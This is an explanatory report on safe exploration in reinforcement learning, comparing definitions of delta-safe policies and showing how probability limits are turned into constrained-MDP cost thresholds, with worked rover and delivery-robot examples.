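# Delta-safe policies and safe exploration in constrained Markov decision processes

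## What problem does safe exploration address?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot) learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. To improve, it has to try actions whose results it does not know, and in the physical world some of those results are permanent. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to gather information about an unknown environment while meeting a safety requirement during and after learning. This requirement is often a limit on probability. A δ-safe policy, for example, is roughly a way of acting that keeps the chance of some stated bad outcome at or below a small number δ.

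*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) illustrates the problem with a Mars rover. The rover is based on the specifications of the Mars Science Laboratory, which stays stable on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only about 5 degrees without slipping. It can therefore drive down many slopes that it cannot climb back up. Instructions from Earth are delayed by 16.6 minutes, during which the rover can travel about 20 metres at top speed, so it has to choose some of its path without help. In a simulation of 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain, a rover using an ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater and covered less ground than one with a safety constraint. The algorithm worked as designed, but its objective rewarded observing uncertain terrain and had no term for whether the rover could get out again.

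Some learning systems avoid this problem because engineers have an accurate simulator or a very large stock of recorded data, so the agent can learn from these without risking a real crash. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have perfect simulators, because the physics is complicated and task-specific data are scarce. An agent that starts in a simulator and continues learning in the real environment still meets situations outside the region it knows to be safe.

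### Learning by trial

The usual mathematical model here is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (for the rover, its possible positions), a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, that is, in one run from a starting state. Since chance enters at every step, algorithms compare policies by their expected return:

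J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. In Moldovan and Abbeel's interpretation of the same formula, later rewards keep their full value, but the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, runs then last 100 steps on average.

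An agent that knew P and r could compute a good policy without trying anything. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience, which covers only the actions it has taken. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) describe the agent's resulting choice between acting greedily on the data it has and taking actions that look worse, and may be unsafe, to learn a more accurate model. An agent that always acts greedily may never find out that an untried action was better.

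The common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for going where the agent has little data. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) calls the underlying principle by its usual name, "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In a typical version, which *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies, an observation that the agent has already seen N times earns a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), so the bonus falls from 1 the first time to 0.1 the hundredth time. R-MAX, an older algorithm that Moldovan and Abbeel adapt for some of their tests, instead adds the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent does not yet know well enough. In both cases, the agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected total of reward plus bonus.

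These formulas have no term for danger, so an unvisited crater gets the same full bonus as an unvisited plain, because both have a count of zero.

### The assumption that mistakes can be undone

The proofs that exploration methods of this kind work rely on an assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel call ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. They put it informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". If the assumption holds, an agent can try everything, because after a bad action it loses only the time it takes to get back. The crater violates the assumption, since no policy leads from the floor to the rim.

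Here "ergodic" has Moldovan and Abbeel's meaning. Papers on regret (the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with a policy that does well from the start) call such an environment "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for a stronger condition, under which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) makes this distinction and describes the weaker assumption as fairly standard. The regret literature also measures how hard it can be to recover from a mistake, using the environment's diameter. This is the longest expected travel time between any two states, in steps, when the agent follows the fastest policy for that trip. If a rover can fall into an inescapable crater, its environment has infinite diameter, so a guarantee that depends on a finite diameter does not apply.

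Some papers, such as *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022), explicitly assume that the agent can always recover after taking a wrong action once. More often the assumption is implicit. Moldovan and Abbeel complained in 2012 that authors present it as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) still finds that nearly all of learning theory assumes errors are recoverable, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

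The assumption can also be implicit in how performance is measured. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with a good policy only from the states the agent has reached. Once a car has crashed, even a good policy could do no better from that state, so the car incurs no further regret under these definitions.

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove the need for this assumption, as Plaut and colleagues show with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes them. The agent can only get the high reward by trying an action that may leave it with low reward permanently. No amount of computation helps, because the agent lacks the information it needs to choose. Unlike an ordinary explorer, a safe explorer therefore needs a rough prior model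 of the environment, a cautious policy that someone already trusts, or a person to ask. Much of the disagreement over methods is about which of these a designer can reasonably expect to have.

### Adding a limit on cost

An ordinary MDP has a single signal, the reward. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds another, the cost c(s, a), which might stand for damage or energy use, or might equal 1 when a robot falls over and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes:

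maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_c(π) is the policy's expected total cost, discounted in the same way as the reward, and d is the cost threshold. A policy that stays within the threshold is feasible. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) traces the constrained MDP framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and calls it the prevalent formalism in the field.

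A constrained MDP lets the designer state the limit directly, as a threshold. The designer could instead keep the ordinary MDP and subtract a penalty from the reward, but would then have to choose the size of the penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this takes tuning and does not guarantee that the resulting policy respects the limit.

Suppose for now that the designer knows P, r and c, so nothing remains to explore. The designer can then find the best feasible policy in two standard ways.

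Linear programming optimises over how often the agent takes each action in each state, instead of over policies. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of x(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a)·c(s, a). Both are linear in x. For the frequencies to be consistent with the environment, total visits to each state must equal the expected starts there plus the discounted arrivals from every state that leads to it. These constraints are also linear, and maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints is routine for problems of moderate size. Dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy.

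The other method subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. The penalty's weight, λ ≥ 0, is a Lagrange multiplier, and for any fixed λ the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. If the best policy for that λ has a cost above the limit d, the algorithm raises λ, and if the cost is below d, it lowers λ. When λ settles at a positive value, the limit is binding and the agent gives up some reward to respect it.

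For example, a rover might have to choose once between drilling fast, which yields 6 samples and wears the drill bit by 2 units, and drilling slowly, which yields 2 samples and causes no wear. Expected wear must not exceed 1 unit. If the rover always has to make the same choice, it can only drill slowly, and it gets 2 samples. The best policy has to randomise, because tossing a fair coin raises the expected yield to 4 samples and keeps expected wear at exactly 1 unit.

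The linear program finds this directly by raising the frequency of fast drilling to one half, the most the constraint allows. With a multiplier λ, fast drilling is better when λ is below 2 and slow drilling is better when it is above 2. At exactly 2 the two tie, so λ doesn't determine how often to do each. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ can therefore alternate between violating the constraint and being too cautious. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) describe this oscillation in the standard multiplier methods, whose policies converge on average even though the latest policy may not.

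In an ordinary MDP, randomising is never necessary, because the best action in a state does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, explain that this property, Bellman's principle, can fail once there is a constraint. Under a limit on total cost, incurring cost in one state leaves less of the limit for the others. Little randomising is needed, though. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result for MDPs that eventually end. With W constraints, some optimal policy consists of a single random draw at the start among W + 1 deterministic policies (two if there is one constraint), each differing from the next in one state. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), where the actions are treatment assignments, derives a related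 bound from Altman's results.

Both methods have limited scalability. Brunke and colleagues observe that they often assume finite sets of states and actions, which suits a grid better than a robot arm. Multipliers are easier to combine with neural networks, which Müller and colleagues give as one reason practitioners prefer them.

### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

In half of its runs, the coin-tossing rover wears its drill by 2 units, twice the threshold. It still satisfies its constraint, which limits only the average wear. Whether an algorithm learns safely therefore depends on what has to stay within the limit, and when.

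The weakest requirement is that the final policy be safe. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, most theoretical results on CMDPs are of this kind. This is enough for training in a simulator, but it allows any number of accidents during training. Keeping the average cost over training within the threshold does not rule them out either. Suppose the threshold is 1 and successive episodes use policies with expected costs of 2, 0, 2 and 0. The overruns and savings cancel, so the summed violation is zero even though half the policies were unsafe. As Müller and colleagues remark, driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for hitting a wall in this one. Efroni and colleagues pointed out this cancellation in 2020 and left open whether multiplier methods could avoid it. Müller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a modified version can, in the sense that the sum of the overruns, with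 no credit for savings, grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

A stricter requirement covers every policy that the agent runs while it learns. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write it as J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n. Early policies may perform poorly, but none may exceed the limit. Most authors use "safe exploration" to mean this requirement, and the agent needs prior knowledge to meet it. Wendl and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, and Yang and colleagues consider the task almost impossible for an agent without any model.

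Accidents can still happen during training even if every policy used is safe. Suppose the limit is a 2% chance of failure per episode and every policy has exactly that chance. Every policy meets the requirement, but over 100 independent episodes the expected number of failures is two, and the chance of at least one is about 87%.

A different goal is to rule out unsafe events entirely, both during training and afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training, and Yang and colleagues require the state to stay within bounds at every time step, indefinitely. Moldovan and Abbeel considered certainty unrealistic in most environments, because some very unlikely sequence of events can nearly always break the system. The two positions are compatible because Yang and colleagues assume a deterministic environment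 and a prior model that gives, for each state and action, a set of possible next states guaranteed to include the true one. The agent takes an action only if every state in the set is safe. This gave zero violations on their classic control tasks. If a gust of wind of any strength is possible, nobody can specify such a set, and limiting the probability of an unsafe event is a more realistic aim.

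Safety guarantees differ in strength as well as timing. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which always hold, from probabilistic constraints, which hold with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints, among which they include the CMDP's limit on expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this limit with a stricter one that requires total cost to stay within the threshold with probability 1. The coin-tossing rover meets the limit on expected cost but fails the stricter one. δ-safety is a probabilistic constraint, and a designer can require it of the final policy alone or of every policy used during learning.

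### A delivery robot with three routes

From here on, this report uses one small example with invented numbers. A delivery robot at its depot can take a short route, take a long route, or stay where it is. The robot fails if it falls and cannot get up, so failure is permanent. The expected returns already include failed runs.

| Choice | Expected return | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.10 |
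| Long route | 4 | 0.01 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

When the table is known, choosing a route is a planning problem that either of the methods above will solve. A robot that has to learn the table from driving alone can discover the 0.10 only by taking the short route repeatedly, which wrecks one robot for every ten trips on average.

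## What does it mean for a policy to be δ-safe?

If the probability of failure must be at most 5%, the delivery robot may take the long route, which has a 1% chance of failure, but not the short one, which has a 10% chance. This assumes that failure means falling over, that the probability covers a single trip, and that the figures are the true probabilities rather than the robot's estimates. Researchers have made different choices on these points when defining "δ-safe" and similar terms, so a policy can be δ-safe under one paper's definition but not under another's.

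### The original definition: getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel introduced the term in 2012. They call a policy safe if an agent following it could still return home when called back. The definition does not list bad states. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly. Whenever the experimenters end the session, perhaps because fuel is running low, the helicopter should be able to land safely with at least a set probability.

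The agent starts in a home state, s₀, and follows an outbound policy, π_o, whose safety is in question. At a recall time, T, the outbound policy stops and a return policy, π_r, takes over. Because the agent is unsure how its environment works, it also has a belief, β, which is a probability distribution over possible transition rules P. Finally, B equals 1 if the agent ever reaches home after the recall, and 0 if it never does. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

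E_β [ E_{s₀, π_o} [ E_{S_T, π_r} [ B ] ] ] ≥ 1 − δ

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. S_T is the agent's state when the recall comes. The innermost expectation is the probability that the return policy gets the agent home from S_T if P is the true transition rule. The middle expectation averages this probability over the states the agent might be in at the recall. The outermost expectation averages the result over possible environments, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each.

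Suppose the delivery robot's belief assigns probability 0.9 to a ramp near its depot being dry and 0.1 to it being icy. If the ramp is dry, the robot can always get back. If the ramp is icy, the robot is at the bottom in 40% of cases when it is recalled, and it gets back up only half the time, so its chance of getting home is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Averaged over the belief, the chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so the policy is δ-safe for δ = 0.02.

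In this formula, δ is the tolerated risk, as in most later papers. Moldovan and Abbeel instead put δ alone on the right-hand side, as the required probability of success. They call it the safety level, and their δ = 0.98 means a tolerated risk of 0.02.

They assume for convenience that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, though a fixed recall time also works. The agent has unlimited time to return home unless the designer adds a deadline, which they mention as a stricter variant. If the agent is certain that its environment is ergodic in their sense, every policy is δ-safe for every δ, because there is always a way back.

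The probability of safety is an average over the agent's belief, so it reflects the agent's uncertainty about the map. In one of their test maps, the squares have heights from 1 to 5 and the agent can climb only one level at a time. If it moves east, it must return over a square it hasn't seen, and one of the five equally likely heights would block the path. The move is therefore safe with probability 0.8. But the square's height is fixed on any particular map, so in repeated runs on that map the agent could get back either every time or never, not 80% of the time.

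The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's belief, because a policy can meet the limit on average over that belief and still exceed it in the real environment. Suppose the delivery robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the city has repaired the short route and removed all its danger. The average risk of the short route is then 5%, which meets a limit of 5%. If the city has not repaired the route, every trip has a risk of 10%, twice the limit.

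### Why simpler definitions fail

Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each.

Safety has to be a property of policies, because the most obvious alternative, labeling certain states or actions as unsafe and forbidding them, can fail. In one counterexample, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, B. One policy is safe at a safety level of 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action that is certain to eventually take the agent into a state it cannot leave, so no label for B fits both policies.

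Small risks add up over repeated visits. If a delivery robot has a 1% chance of falling each time it crosses an icy kerb, a policy that makes it cross five times has a total risk of 4.9%, and one that makes it cross six times has a risk of 5.9%. Under a limit of 5%, the first policy is acceptable and the second is not, although both use the same kerb.

Safety also depends on what the agent would have done in states it did not reach. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is sent at random to one of two equally likely states. Each state offers a harmless action and a harmful one that always leads to a bad state. If the probability of reaching a bad state may be at most 0.5, the agent can plan to take the harmful action in one state but not both. Whether that action is acceptable in the first state therefore depends on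 the agent's plan for the second, even if the agent never reaches the second.

A state can also satisfy the constraint now but lead to a violation later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraint now, from the feasible set, which depends on the policy and contains the states from which that policy will keep satisfying it. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is in the safe set but not in the feasible set.

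The formula requires the agent to commit to a single return policy, and the average over environments applies to that policy. It would be simpler to require only that a way back exists in each environment the agent thinks possible, but this condition can hold even when the agent doesn't know which way to go. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, the agent considers two environments equally likely. The way back from B runs through state U in one environment and state L in the other. A way back exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so if the wrong way is a dead end, it has only an even chance of getting home.

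The remaining simplification, replacing the belief with a single average environment, can make an unsafe policy look safe. If a door closes behind the delivery robot, the robot might believe there is a 50% chance that the door is unlocked and will open at the first push, and a 50% chance that it is locked. In the average environment, every push has an independent 50% chance of working, so ten pushes get the robot out with probability 99.9%. In reality, all the pushes depend on whether the door is locked, so if the first fails, the rest will too, and the robot's chance of getting out is 50% however often it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample also consists of two equally likely environments and a policy that is safe only in their average. In their Mars simulation, a constraint based on the average environment did no better than having no constraint.

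Their definition of δ-safety is hard to use directly because deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

### Unsafe states, and how long to avoid them

Most later definitions use an unsafe set instead of a home state. This set contains the states that the designer has labelled as failures, such as a fall or a collision. The idea predates the 2012 paper. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) cites a definition by Geibel and Wysotzki, in which risk is the probability of driving the system into a set of states known beforehand. Moldovan and Abbeel also list alternatives that their framework can handle, including a limit on leaving a predefined safe set.

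The designer still has to decide how long the agent must stay out of the unsafe set, and the later definitions differ most on this choice.

**The whole run.** Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

P( s_t is in the safe set for every t ≥ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The number in the name is the probability of success, so they would call a policy with a 5% risk 0.95-safe. They note that this is stricter than an earlier definition, which required only that the agent be in the safe set with probability 1 − δ at each time step. Suppose a robot always brushes against a wall exactly once in 100 steps, at a random step. The probability that it is touching the wall at any given step is 0.01, so the policy meets the earlier definition with δ = 0.01, even though the robot is certain to touch the wall at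 some point. If failure is permanent, the two definitions agree, because a robot that has failed at any point is still in a failed state at the last step.

The whole-run definition is still in use. Heck and colleagues limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state. The training method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) can handle a version with a fixed number of steps, among other constraints.

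When a run has no end, the whole-run definition may be impossible to satisfy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system whose next state is pure Gaussian noise, a random draw from a bell curve. A bell curve has no outer limit, so every draw has some chance of landing outside any bounded safe set, and over infinitely many draws the system is certain to leave the set. The paper therefore considers only a fixed number of steps, K, and calls a policy K-step δ-safe for a starting state if, from that state, it keeps the system in the safe set for all K steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

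The δ that Curi and colleagues use covers only the random noise. They give a separate probability, with its own symbol, to the possibility that the agent's model of its environment is wrong. The 2012 definition includes uncertainty about the environment in the average, so that uncertainty uses up some of the tolerated risk. A δ of 0.05 can therefore mean different things in two papers, even when the event and the time span are the same.

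*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) defines safety until the task ends instead of over a fixed number of steps, because a policy can satisfy the limit with certainty during those steps and still reach an unsafe state afterwards. In the paper, a state is p-safe under a policy if, starting from that state, the probability of reaching a forbidden state before a goal state is at most p. The run stops when it reaches either one, so its length is random.

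This definition suits a robot with a delivery to make, but it doesn't cover anything that happens after the delivery. A robot that stays at the depot forever reaches neither kind of state, so its risk is 0. Mazumdar and colleagues exclude such policies by assuming that every run ends within some maximum time, whatever the policy, and that the designer knows an upper bound on that time.

**A discounted period.** Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, average over runs of every length, giving longer runs less weight:

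(1 − γ) · Σ_h γ^h · P( no failure in a run of length h ) ≥ 1 − δ

The sum starts at h = 0, and the weights (1 − γ)γ^h add up to 1. The left-hand side is therefore the probability that the agent has not failed by a random stopping time, with the same chance of stopping at every step. δ is called the tolerated failure probability, and the condition is called a chance constraint. Because failure is treated as permanent, the condition is equivalent to a limit on expected cost, which is convenient for algorithms.

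Discounting is convenient, but it gives late failures very little weight. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 500 has a discounted failure probability of about 0.007, which is below a limit of 1%. The random recall time in the 2012 definition has the same effect. If a policy is certain to drive a rover into a crater at step 500, it still counts as safe at a safety level of 0.99, because the recall nearly always comes earlier.

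*Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as δ-safe if there is a subset V of the safe states such that, from every state in V, the policy's next state is also in V with probability at least 1 − δ.

The definition uses the subset V to rule out the car heading for the wall too fast to stop. The car's next state is still safe, so it would pass a test that checks only whether the next state is in the safe set. But it cannot be in V, because V may contain only states from which the policy is likely to stay in V. Lederer and colleagues therefore describe their definition as stronger than the simpler test.

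The 2022 and 2023 papers share an author, Armin Lederer, but δ has a different meaning in each. With δ = 0.05 and K = 100, a K-step δ-safe policy as defined by Curi and colleagues survives 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. The later definition of δ-safe guarantees a probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, of surviving the same number of steps.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses Δ-bounded safety. The designer writes a logical formula, for example "no collision, and stop at a red light". A state passes the safety test if, from there, the policy satisfies the formula for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − Δ. The agent repeats the test at every step, each time looking n steps ahead.

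A policy can pass every test and still have a risk above Δ over the whole run. If the risk is a constant 0.5% per step, the risk over the next 10 steps is always 4.9%, which is within a limit of 5%, but the risk over 100 steps is 39%.

| Definition | Event to avoid | Time span | Meaning of the number | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-safe, Moldovan and Abbeel | Being unable to get home | Up to a random recall, then no deadline | Required probability of success | Chance, recall time and belief about the environment |
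| (1 − δ)-safe, Paternain and colleagues | Leaving the safe set | Whole run | δ is the tolerated risk | Chance in the true environment |
| K-step δ-safe, Curi and colleagues | Leaving the safe set | K steps from a given state | Tolerated risk | Random noise |
| p-safe, Mazumdar and colleagues | Reaching a forbidden state before a goal | Until either happens | Tolerated risk | Chance, from a given state |
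| Chance constraint, Wagener and colleagues | Entering a permanent failure state | Discounted, so late failures count less | Tolerated risk | Chance and a random stopping time |
| δ-safe, Lederer and colleagues | Leaving the subset V | One step | Tolerated risk per step | Chance in a single step, from each state in V |
| Δ-bounded safety, Goodall and Belardinelli | Violating the safety formula | Next n steps | Tolerated risk | Chance, from a given state |

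The difference in what δ means is the easiest one in the table to overlook. A "0.05-safe" policy in the 2012 sense needs only a 5% chance of returning home, while one in the 2023 sense may have at most a 5% chance of failing at each step.

### From risk per step to risk per run

If a policy has a risk of ε at every step, its risk over K steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^K

If the risk is 0.001 per step, the risk over a run of 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The policy meets a per-step limit of 0.001 but exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the whole run. It would meet the second limit if the run had at most 51 steps.

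The same policy gets a different number under almost every definition:

| Time span | Risk | With a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 | Passes |
| Next 10 steps | 0.01 | Passes |
| 100 steps | 0.095 | Fails |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | about 0.01 | Passes |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | about 0.09 | Fails |
| No time limit | 1 | Fails |

Designers often choose the discount factor for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making training more stable. Under a discounted definition, that choice alone can determine whether a policy counts as δ-safe.

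A per-step limit can also forbid the safer of two policies and allow the riskier one. Suppose one path takes 5 steps with a risk of 0.002 each, and another takes 100 steps with a risk of 0.001 each. A per-step limit of 0.001 forbids the first path and allows the second, even though the total risk is about 1% for the first and 9.5% for the second. For a robot that has to reach a destination, the total risk is usually what matters, so a per-step limit makes most sense when the length of the run is fixed or unknown.

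A designer who wants a total risk of at most δ can calculate the risk to allow at each step. For δ = 0.05 over 100 steps, the exact per-step limit is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.000513. A simpler rule divides δ by the number of steps, which gives 0.0005. This rule works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a result called the union bound. The bound holds whether or not the events are independent, but it is too conservative when they tend to happen together. For example, if a loose wheel causes most of a robot's collisions, they will be concentrated in a few runs, and the sum will overstate the share of runs with a collision.

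Paternain and colleagues prove a version of this rule for the whole-run definition. For a run with time steps 0 to T, a policy is (1 − δ)-safe if the probability of being outside the safe set, averaged over the time steps, is at most δ/(T + 1). Longer runs therefore have a much stricter limit, and there may be no policy that meets it.

The risk need not be divided equally among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) studies an agent that may take an untested action only if a backup policy could then keep the remaining risk within a budget for that step. If the budgets add up to at most ε, and the backup policy itself has a risk of at most ε from the start, the whole run has a risk of at most ε. This works even for an endless run if the budgets shrink fast enough, whereas constant budgets, however small, would eventually add up to more than ε. For example, budgets of 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on,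 each half the one before, never add up to more than 0.05.

This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to the 2012 definition, because the risk in that definition comes partly from the agent's belief. In the door example, the probability of being stuck is 0.5 after one push and still 0.5 after a hundred. Converting a per-step figure to a whole-run figure would give the wrong answer, for the same reason that using the average environment does.

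### Stuck but undamaged

The definitions also differ on which policies are dangerous. A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater may be upright and working perfectly. If the designer has labelled only crashes and rollovers as unsafe, the rover can stay there indefinitely without entering an unsafe state. It satisfies every definition in the first table that uses an unsafe set without a goal, but fails the 2012 definition because it cannot get home. P-safety does not cover this case, because it assumes that every run eventually reaches a forbidden state or a goal.

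The designer could label the crater floor as unsafe if somebody has already surveyed the terrain and knows which slopes the rover can climb. In unknown terrain, the transition rule determines which states the rover cannot return from, and the agent is exploring to learn that rule. Wagener and colleagues, for example, assume that the designer knows the unsafe set but not the transition rule. This is reasonable for a walking robot, because anyone can say in advance that falling over is bad, but much less reasonable for a trap that the designer can recognise only by knowing the transition rule.

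A policy can also meet the 2012 definition but fail one that uses an unsafe set. A delivery robot that drives through a crowded playground and returns to its depot undamaged meets the 2012 definition, which depends only on whether the robot gets home. Under a definition with an unsafe set, the same trip would count as a failure if the designer had labelled the playground unsafe. Using a home state therefore guards well against losing the robot but poorly against harm to anyone else.

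*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reflects how different the two ideas are. It compares seven common kinds of safety constraint and shows how they relate mathematically, but its framework does not include the requirement of being able to return.

Some researchers require both. The 2016 paper on Gaussian processes describes an algorithm that explores without taking unsafe actions or getting stuck. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, set two limits for a system that has to run many times from the same starting conditions. At each moment of a run, the system must be in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. At the end of the run, it must be in a region from which it can be reset, with probability at least 1 − ξ. They point out that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in its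 early phases, before irreversible reactions take place. A batch past that point may still be at a safe temperature and pressure, and so meet the first limit, but operators can no longer reset it.

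## How does a limit on probability become a cost constraint?

The standard methods for constrained MDPs limit an expected total cost, summed over the steps of a run. δ-safety instead limits the probability that a run is unsafe, and one failure at any step makes the whole run unsafe. To use the standard methods, a designer needs a cost whose expected total equals or exceeds that probability.

### Charging once for a failure

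Suppose that failure is permanent, as it is for the delivery robot that falls and cannot get up. Let the cost be 1 at the step when the robot enters the unsafe set and 0 at every other step, including all the steps it then spends lying on the ground. In a single run, the total cost C is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is therefore

E[C] = 1 · P(failure) + 0 · P(no failure) = P(failure)

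Without discounting, a CMDP with cost threshold d = δ thus limits the probability of failure to δ, and the conversion involves no approximation.

The robot must incur the cost of falling only once. If it fell at step 10 of 100 and incurred a cost of 1 at every later step too, its total would be about 90, and the expected cost would measure time spent on the ground rather than the probability of falling. Wagener and colleagues prevent this by splitting failure into two states. An agent that fails enters a state with a cost of 1. Whatever action it takes there, it then moves to a state with a cost of 0, where it stays forever.

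For the delivery robot, this gives the short route an expected cost of 0.10 and the long route 0.01. With δ = 0.05, the best policy takes the short route with probability 4/9 and the long route otherwise. Its expected cost is exactly 0.05, and its expected return is 6.67, compared with 4 for the long route alone. The two routes have the same Lagrangian value when the multiplier is about 67, so a designer who sets this limit is in effect treating a wrecked robot as a loss of 67 units of return. The 5% risk is an average over the random choice of route, and a trip on the short route still carries a 10% risk.

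### Failing before a random stopping time

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount future costs, so a failure at step t counts as γ^t instead of 1. The expected discounted total is still a probability, but it is the probability that the agent fails before a random stop, which has probability 1 − γ after each step.

Let c_t be the cost at step t. The probability of failing by step h is E[c₀ + … + c_h], because at most one of these costs is 1. The chance constraint of Wagener and colleagues averages over runs of every length, with weight (1 − γ)γ^h for a run that ends at step h. The cost c_t appears in every run that ends at step t or later, and the weights of those runs add up to

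(1 − γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t

The weighted average of the failure probabilities is therefore equal to the discounted expected cost:

(1 − γ) Σ_h γ^h · P(failure by step h) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_t ] = J_c(π)

In their appendix, Wagener and colleagues use this argument to show that the chance constraint with limit δ is the same as a CMDP with threshold δ. (Their main text ends each run one step earlier, which changes the result by a factor of γ, or 1% when γ = 0.99.) They also prove that the cost can be 1 − γ for every step the agent spends in a failed state, instead of 1 on entry. By the sum above, a failure at step t still has a total cost of γ^t.

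As before, the weight γ^t is the probability that a run reaches step t if it stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. J_c(π) is therefore the probability that the run fails before it stops. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) similarly shows that if episodes end this way, the discounted safety value equals the probability that no violation occurs before the end.

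Real runs seldom end this way, so a late failure, such as the rover's fall into a crater at step 500, can add almost nothing to the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 300 has a discounted cost of 0.99^300, or about 0.049, which satisfies a limit of 0.05. The next table assumes that failures can happen only at one particular step and gives the largest true probability of failure that would satisfy the same limit.

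| Step of failure | Discounted cost of a certain failure | Largest failure probability that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 13.7% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 37% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 100% |

An algorithm can therefore satisfy the constraint by postponing a failure instead of preventing it. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) calls a discount factor of 0.99 common for tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and calculates that it reduces a reward of 1 a thousand steps away to about 0.00004. With γ = 0.999, the certain failure at step 300 would have a discounted cost of 0.74, and the policy would fail the test. But the same paper links undiscounted training to instability.

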